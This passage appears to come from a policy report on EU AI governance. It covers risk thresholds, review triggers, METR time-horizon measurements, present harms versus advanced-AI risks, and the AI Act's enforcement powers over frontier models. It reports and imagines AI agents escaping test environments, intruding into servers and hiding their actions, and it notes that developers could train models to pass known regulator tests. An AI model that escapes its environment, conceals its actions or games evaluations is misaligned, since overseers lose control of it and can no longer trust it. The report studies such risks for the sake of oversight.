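Officials can make this harder. Drafters should build the loss estimate from parts that others can check, such as the number of hospitals a cyberattack would close, for how many days, and at what cost per day. They should name a past event that supports each part, repeat the calculation with one-tenth of the loss, and publish both thresholds. They should treat the share of the loss that a rule would prevent in the same way, because there is often no evidence that a rule would, for example, halve the loss. Officials still have to compare a measure that passes this test with other uses of the same €1 billion.

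Some losses, such as human extinction, cannot be sensibly priced. An official who assigns extinction a value in euros largely determines the result of a cost-benefit analysis by choosing that value. It is better to leave such outcomes out of the calculation and describe them in words beside it, so that ministers can see they are making a judgment.

### Triggers

A body can also postpone part of a decision if it agrees in advance on a trigger, an observable event or measurement that sets off a stated response. Triggers suit measures that would be too expensive today but might become necessary faster than a legislature can act.

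Policy advice can outlast the reasons for it if it doesn't say what evidence should prompt a review. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) told policymakers to focus mostly on harms more urgent than existential risk, arguing in part that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. OpenAI's October 2026 figures are such evidence. The advice may still be right for other reasons, but readers in 2025 would have benefited from knowing what finding should make them reconsider it.

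OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. One such sign could be how often a company's agents complete research tasks. For example, the AI Office might decide to act once agents at any developer complete half of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's rate rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. If it kept rising by about three points a month, it would reach 50% around March 2027, so governments would need to start designing their response before then.

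The agreement therefore has to specify the response. In this example, the developer might have 30 days to give outside evaluators its results for unreleased models, and the office might have another 60 days to decide whether to demand tighter security. The first step should be modest because some alarms will be false. If the only response is to stop all training, officials will avoid acknowledging that the trigger has been met.

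Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research that is supposed to constrain the company, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached that threshold. After METR published its study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed it, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' access depends on company policy, so they have little leverage in such a dispute.

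Even honest measurements can be misleading. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A company that gave its agents more monitoring and less coding would report a higher average success rate even if its AI had not improved. To prevent this, the office could set the mix of tasks in advance and have outside evaluators check a sample.

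Triggers can also relax rules. A reporting duty could lapse if AI systems' success rate on long research tasks stayed flat for two years. Supporters of *AI as Normal Technology* would have a reason to accept the duty, and people who expect rapid change would see little risk in the lapse clause, since they think the condition will never arise.

### How often to look again

Every rule about AI relies on a forecast that the rule will still make sense at its next review. The usual test of this forecast is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart of these time horizons a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

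Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April that the horizon was now doubling every four months or so. The difference grows very large over a four-year review interval:

| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth in four years | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 7 | About 116 times | 3.3 times |
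| 4 months | 12 | 4,096 times | 8 times |

Starting from 12 hours, a 116-fold increase gives about eight months of full-time work for one person, and a 4,096-fold increase gives more than 24 years. These figures show only that four years is a long time under either assumption, and they are not forecasts of what AI will do in 2030. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is faster than either assumption and would mean 16 doublings in four years.

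The measure is least reliable for the best models. METR has few very long tasks, and it has guessed how long a person would need for many of them. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that prediction was much too low. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that then determined the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Developers also train their models on similar tasks.

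Much ordinary work falls outside METR's time-horizon measure. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. METR also doesn't report a horizon at 99% reliability, which is closer to what a hospital would need. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and wrote in the title of that update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

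For setting review dates, the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon, and it seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The blog post is pseudonymous, although its code is public. It also didn't test for the possible bias of METR using stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

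As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must review the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and assess enforcement by 2 August 2031. The 2026 amendments changed several other deadlines in the Act, so these dates are best checked against the consolidated text.

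Under this schedule, the yearly check does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, where the technology is changing fastest. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold that helps determine which models carry the heaviest duties, but changing the duties requires a new law. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the first enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. At that pace, a change resulting from the 2029 review would take effect in late 2034.

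A yearly check of the rules for general-purpose models would cost little, because a small team could compare a few published measurements with the ones on which the rules were based. The team could start a full review early if a trigger had been met. The Commission could do this without amending Article 112, since it can propose changes to the Act at any time. It did so in November 2025, long before any full review was due.

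## Setting priorities between present harms and advanced-AI risks

A yearly check needs only a small team, but someone has to release those staff from other work. An authority that assigns its best engineers to frontier models has fewer of them to examine recruitment software, and ministers have limited time to read briefings on AI. The argument over how to divide that time began well before the incidents of 2026.

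### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 the science journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A few weeks earlier, AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal's editors dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes and attacks these passages in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023).

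The charge holds only if attention to advanced AI comes at the expense of work on present harms.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, makes a milder version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and are willing to borrow forecasting methods. They object to the share of attention and money that goes to artificial general intelligence, and above all to calculations in which even a 1% chance of an event affecting a virtually infinite number of future people outweighs any harm to people alive now. Under such calculations, a violation of somebody's rights can never take priority. They add that the probabilities used are personal judgments collected in surveys and have little in common with the measured odds of a coin toss.

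They are right about the calculation, which has the same fault as an invented loss of €10 trillion in a break-even formula. But an official can worry about loss of control without counting people not yet born. The harms that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about, such as a million deaths by 2030, would fall on people alive today.

Loi and colleagues also think that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, neglect dangers that arise through long chains of causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then cooperate less and be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) reached a similar conclusion, as did Kasirzadeh in her work on accumulative catastrophes. If they are right, someone who cares only about human survival still has a reason to fund work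 on present harms. Nobody has estimated how strong that reason is, and Loi and colleagues accept that their suspicion of bias needs more research.

Loi and colleagues give more concrete evidence on money and influence. Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about advanced AI have had access to power, but not that their concerns displaced work on present harms. Loi and colleagues give no comparable figure for present harms and no sign that the donor would otherwise have paid for audits of welfare software.

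They remark that a focus on long-term risks suits companies because those risks do not threaten current profits. This was also more persuasive in 2025, before the EU could fine developers for failing to address loss of control.

A House of Lords committee in Britain took a position between the two camps. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. It also accepted that it could not rule out catastrophic risks, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators for them. The article itself objects to how wealthy countries choose which risk counts as most important, when countries such as Kenya had serious misinformation campaigns even before large language models.

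### Why neglect could be the graver error

Price answers the editors of *Nature* with a rule from safety engineering. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He shortens this to "big bang, low bar". Emergency doctors follow the rule when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because they consider a wrongful conviction worse.

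His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers questioned afterwards by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100.

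Price thinks the editors of *Nature* behaved rather like the managers, since they dismissed a warning from leading specialists without having comparable expertise. For AI that could threaten human survival, he proposes commercial flying as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident in 10 million flights.

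No developer could prove that a new model meets such a standard, so a government that made it a condition of release would in effect ban every model. Price uses the figure for a less demanding purpose, deciding whether a risk deserves serious attention, and the rule is sound for that. Some people object that the rule lets anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities AI specialists give are "very far from tiny". That depends on which specialists an official asks, and Price concedes that major figures disagree, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside.

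The rule doesn't help much in setting a budget. It requires an authority to include loss of control but doesn't specify whether to assign three people to the subject or thirty. Price, who used to direct two Cambridge centres that study such risks, wants the same community to work on both these risks and present harms, and calls the recent polarisation itself an unnecessary distraction.

### Testing the distraction claim

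Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers divided participants in each experiment into four groups. The first read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. The second read five about immediate harms such as bias, the third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these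 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
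| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also became more worried about what AI could do now, a clear result in the opposite direction. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact, whichever headlines they had read.

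The paper's title is slightly stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction but don't prove that there is none. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage. Still, the three experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people forget about bias.

Participants in the experiments could raise all their ratings at once, but a minister who becomes more worried about everything still has the same number of inspectors. Lobbyists, donors, political leaders and recent scandals also influence which issues reach the minister. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, likewise separates individuals from institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but leaves open what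 happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

To test whether interest in advanced AI crowds out work on present harms, a researcher would have to compare budgets, staff hours and parliamentary time before and after a surge in that interest. The available figures are only snapshots. Knowing the size of the AI Office's safety unit, for example, is not enough to tell whether its posts would otherwise have gone to people checking recruitment tools. In the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, detailed measures are about as common for dangerous capabilities as for discrimination. This offers no evidence of crowding out, but nobody knows what officials would have written if they had not been aware of dangerous capabilities.

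### What European experts feared, wanted and expected

A small study of European specialists gives a better idea of how people close to policy rank these risks. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of Saeri and colleagues' survey method designed to bring out disagreements. They invited 203 people in spring 2024 and 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only three came from industry.

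In the first round, participants could choose up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and nine chose bias and discrimination. Seven chose job losses, seven chose the erosion of citizens' knowledge and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

The question was about democracy, so the result may not reflect a general preference for addressing present harms first. When the same people ranked seven emerging issues, the misalignment and safety of advanced models came fourth, with an average rank of 3.76. AI infrastructure came first with 3.38, and ethical and trustworthy AI in general was well behind at 4.33. The most common fear, concentration of market power, involves both present harms and advanced-AI risks, because a few companies already dominate the market and more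 capable AI could make their position much stronger.

The panel also scored several possible developments from 1 to 5, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable.

| Possible development | Desirable | Probable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance of AI by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| New citizen panels or similar bodies in the EU | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
| An AI Office with the power and resources to enforce the law | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
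| Severe limits on ever larger models, for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
| AI moving too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 | −2.51 |

These are averages from about 20 people, so small differences are not meaningful. Still, the panel clearly expected much less of what it wanted than it would have liked, and it also expected the outcome it wanted least.

Officials should not set budgets from ratings, because people readily call something important when they don't have to place it above something else. For example, the panel rated citizen participation as very desirable. But when Ojanen and colleagues asked the same people to rank five aims of AI governance, participation came last, narrowly behind the safety of advanced models and well behind transparency and fairness.

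In the second round, the experts considered what would keep EU rules useful as the technology changed. They gave the highest score to resources for the AI Office and national authorities, which 12 of the 18 who answered gave the maximum. A technology-neutral definition of AI scored lower, although the Commission had great confidence in one. A panel with more people from companies might have been less enthusiastic about enforcement. The experts also answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

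### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that present harms and advanced AI mostly call for the same rules. If so, much of the argument over priority is unnecessary. They say both need oversight at every stage, from a model's design to changes made after its release. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The same exercise can show whether the model produces abuse, how easily someone can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains.

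They also make two political arguments. The first is that legislators find it easier to amend an existing law than to pass a new one, so rules against today's harms make later rules easier to pass. The second is that fear of catastrophe can win over people who would not have supported a law about discrimination or privacy. The late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act partly supports the first argument, although negotiators had to devise separate duties for them.

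Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that work on present harms and work on advanced-AI risks will get in each other's way. This is a fair description of laws, since one rule can require tests for both, but it describes staffing poorly. A specialist who can tell whether a model treats women's CVs unfairly may have no idea how to test whether it can break into a hospital's network, so somebody still has to pay two teams.

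They also see it as an advantage that some laws might discourage open-source AI, which is hard to regulate. The panel that Ojanen and colleagues questioned leaned towards more investment in open-source AI, as a check on the largest companies. So people who all favour strict rules may still want opposite things.

Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) is more convincing because it claims less. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while they were writing it. The paper borrows a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a rule together and set aside their different reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and people cannot settle the underlying dispute soon.

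Stix and Maas suggest four areas where people concerned with present harms and people concerned with future risks might agree on policy: publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that secretly steer what people think. One person may support limits on the last of these because they worry about companies that profit from manipulating their customers, while another may support the same limits because they worry that a future regime could fix its own values in place for good.

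They support their case with historical examples. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result, while scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 arms treaty between the superpowers. These are a few selected cases, and the treaty had many causes besides the scientists' agreement.

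Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down as soon as circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. They can also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. The worst outcome is a vague agreement, for example that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". Everybody signs it, but it requires nothing of them and hides the real dispute. A certification scheme with named tests is much harder to agree on, but people can check whether it has been set up.

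### A way to sort measures

An official can turn these arguments into a routine for a list of proposals.

1. Write each measure as an action, with the name of the body that would carry it out and the staff and money it needs.
2. Ask whether somebody who cared only about present harms would support it at its full cost. Then ask the same about somebody who cared only about advanced AI. If both would, adopt it first.
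3. If only one of them would, ask whether the other would still object if the measure were free. If not, the quarrel is over resources, and the official should compare what the next post or the next million euros would achieve in each place.
4. If the other would object even to a free measure, the two aims conflict. Look for conditions that reduce the conflict, and send the rest to elected politicians.
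5. Record each side's reasons, so that everyone can see when the agreement no longer holds.

Incident reporting, outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers all pass at step 2. For example, one form could cover both a hospital tool that overlooks tumours and an agent that leaves its test environment. Each report would include the model, the safeguards in use, the people affected and how long it took someone to notice. The authority would need one legal duty, one deadline and one secure website. A whistleblower at either company could tell the authority about a missing report, which would have helped the Commission when it learned of some incidents from the newspapers.

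Even a measure this popular creates competition for investigators' time once the reports come in. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority receives 300 reports a year and has five investigators who each work 200 days, for a total of 1,000 days. Reading each report takes half a day, which leaves 850 days for investigations. A full investigation takes 30 days, so the team can finish 28 and cannot investigate the other 272 reports. If it always picks the most dramatic reports, it will always choose those about escaped agents first. It could instead reserve a share of investigations for each kind of harm, or choose some reports at random.

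Step 3 usually concerns inspection staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority can hire either auditors for recruitment software or testers for frontier models. One auditor can cover one product a year. The largest product screens 30% of job applicants, the five largest together screen 80%, and the next five screen 2% each. A testing team needs at least four people to achieve anything.

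| Posts | How the authority fills them | Applicants covered | Frontier models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 auditors | 90% | No |
| 10 | 6 auditors, 4 testers | 82% | Yes |
| 5 | 5 auditors | 80% | No |
| 5 | 1 auditor, 4 testers | 30% | Yes |

With ten posts, staffing the testing team reduces coverage by eight percentage points, which most people would accept. With five posts, it reduces coverage by 50 points. Someone who considered only which problem was bigger would give all the posts to one side in both cases. An authority with five posts might do better to rely on another country's test results, since two testers of its own would be a waste of money. More staff would make the dispute less bitter, which is another reason to provide the resources that the Delphi panel put first.

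Faster adoption of AI conflicts with slower development, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a European government subsidises AI in hospitals while asking developers to slow down. Much medical AI, such as software that reads scans, does not need a frontier model. When a hospital does use one, its fees help fund the next model, but the subsidy would be a small part of the largest developers' revenue.

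Dependence on a single model is a bigger problem. If hundreds of hospitals write their letters with one model, a regulator who finds a serious fault in it will hesitate to restrict it. The government could reduce this conflict by funding only tools that can switch to another model, and by requiring hospitals to practise switching once a year. Some conflict would remain, because a slowdown would delay better models that might help patients. Technical staff can describe what patients might lose, but politicians have to decide whether to accept it.

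### The EU's choices in autumn 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, tried to address both present harms and advanced-AI risks in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* to the European Parliament on 16 September. Near the start, she said that the "dizzying speed of change and technology" was affecting jobs and livelihoods. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports her later warning that new frontier models would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She described agents that had escaped their environments as a sign of growing danger from self-improving models.

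She then backed a slowdown. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time "to pace the frontier", and that governments should be equally clear. She promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. This put her at odds with Donald Trump, who had dismissed the alarm, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

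In the same speech, von der Leyen asked for faster adoption of AI, including in factories, hospital wards, farming and energy grids, with initiatives to follow in November (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). She also said people must remain at the centre and technology should strengthen what they can do, not replace them (Eunews, *AI and climate*, 2026).

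She reconciled the two by arguing that Europe can draw the greatest value from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. A factory that has barely begun to use the models of 2025, for example, loses little if the models of 2027 come out a year late. Europe would also give up little by taking this position, because most of the sacrifice would fall on American companies. Sceptics in the Parliament noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

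She proposed to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security. Both sides could support this at step 2 if the evaluations cover discrimination as well as hacking. The extra computing power she promised would compete with other spending, and she gave no figures. She also called for pacing frontier AI development, but the only means she offered was a meeting.

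Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on advanced-AI risks, welcomed the speech's directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the language of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "copied almost wholesale". Her complaint is similar to the suspicion in the *Nature* editorial that talk of powerful AI benefits the companies that make it. Companies can also gain from a slowdown if it protects their lead, so officials should ask who would check that they had slowed down, and how.

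Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to loosen digital rules. He was referring to the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. It postponed the rules for recruitment software and for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The product rules were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

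The delay from August 2026 to December 2027 means that recruitment tools will not have to meet the Act's testing and documentation requirements for another 16 months. A tool that screens 300,000 job applicants a year would screen 400,000 in that time. Data-protection and equality law still apply, but under those laws an applicant often has to suspect unfair treatment before anybody investigates.

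The delay is the closest the EU has come to a real test of the distraction claim, because rules on a present harm fell behind rules on loss of control. The explanations for it have little to do with extinction. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it pointed to technical standards that were not ready. Ojanen and colleagues describe the package as a response to geopolitical competition, and Vranken blames lobbying. Some politicians may have found it easier to postpone the hiring rules because they could point to tough rules for frontier models, but none of these critics makes that argument. On this evidence, unfinished standards and concern about competitiveness delayed protection for job applicants.

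European leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November, and the industrial AI blueprint followed on 30 November. For any adoption programme of this kind, the Commission and national governments can, without waiting for the new dates, refuse to fund a recruitment or staff-management system unless its supplier meets the postponed duties from the first day. They can also require every funded project to be able to switch models. Neither condition needs a new law, and the second would make it easier to restrict a dangerous model later.

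## Binding rules for the most capable models

The European Commission already has the legal power to restrict a dangerous model. Since August 2026, it can demand information from the developers of the most capable models, test the models, order them off the EU market and impose fines. The Croatian news site tportal describes the unit in charge as the world's first permanent regulator with binding rules for such models. Whether the rules apply depends on a model's capabilities, whereas the duties planned in 2021 depended on how people used an AI system.

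A hypothetical example shows how the rules fit together. A developer plans to train a model at a steady pace over 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). The developer will sell the model in Europe to hospitals for help with letters and to software firms as a coding agent.

### Classification and notification

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Testing every new model would take far too many people, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies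 were developing at the time.

Training the hypothetical model will take fifty times the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer's computers perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the model reaches the threshold at the end of the second day, with 98% of its training still to come.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. Companies have to reserve chips and electricity long before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals (its introductory explanations), developers are expected to know in advance that they will pass the threshold. The two weeks should therefore start when the developer settles its training plan. Even if they started on the second day of training, the developer would have to notify the Commission by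 day 16, with 84% of the training still to come.

The developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That would be hard to show for a coding agent fifty times over the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands and the Commission adds the model to a public list, which it must keep up to date.

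### Duties before and after release

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
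- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

They also have the same duties as every other provider of a general-purpose model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

In the invented example, testers would check whether the coding agent can break into a network and whether it hides what it has done. The hospital letters are less obviously a systemic risk. The Act's definition includes harm to public health that can spread at scale, so a fault that reached hundreds of hospitals through one model might qualify. A lawyer for the developer could argue that bad letters are not a risk specific to very capable models.

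Article 55 doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. For more detailed guidance, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework stating in advance what level of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model stays within that level. It also agrees to bring in outside evaluators and to monitor the model after release.

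Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The Commission's list for the start of enforcement, as AP reported it, also includes threats to fundamental rights, which are part of the Act's definition. Neither list includes falling demand for human labour or the concentration of power, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked second among their concerns.

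*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more questions and more detailed ones.

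Refusing to sign the Code may still have advantages. Virkkunen has said that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. But Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing, doesn't mention outsiders, so a company that hasn't signed could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose the coding agent gets onto the internet during a test and into the servers of a European hospital supplier. The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting such incidents "without undue delay." A signatory has five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

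The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If nobody notices an intrusion for three weeks, a report that arrives 26 days after it began is still on time. It would therefore be very useful for the AI Office to collect data on the delay between an agent's first unauthorised action and its discovery.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The reporting duty seems to work for incidents that a company has found and understood, but the Commission learned of some others from the press.

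The AI Office then asks questions, preferably in informal talks that the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If the talks are not enough, it uses its formal powers, the first of which is a request for information under Article 91. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

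If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, in which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that officials may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do. Otherwise, a developer could learn from the logs which tests the office uses and train its next model to pass them.

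The Commission can hire independent experts for this work, and it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of experts, because developers pay many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

### Restriction and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses can be fined. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the matter. In the invented case, the developer might promise to disconnect its test machines from the internet and let outsiders verify this.

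The article lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the duties of all general-purpose providers, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, but it is a drastic way to make a company improve its tests. In practice, the milder option of requesting measures depends on whether the AI Office has people who can evaluate a frontier model.

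In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including a block on a model's release, under its procedural rules of July 2026. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight. A company might challenge this power in court, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures and the Commission wrote these rules without the Parliament.

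Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the Act, false or missing information, refusal of access and failure to carry out requested measures. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

| Worldwide annual turnover (illustrative) | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
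| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |

Press reports often give other figures. The Indian Express mentions fines of up to 7%, but that rate applies to prohibited practices such as the new "nudification" ban. For the developer with a turnover of €30 billion, 7% would be €2.1 billion, more than twice the real maximum. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 sets only one ceiling.

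Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

### What a compute threshold misses

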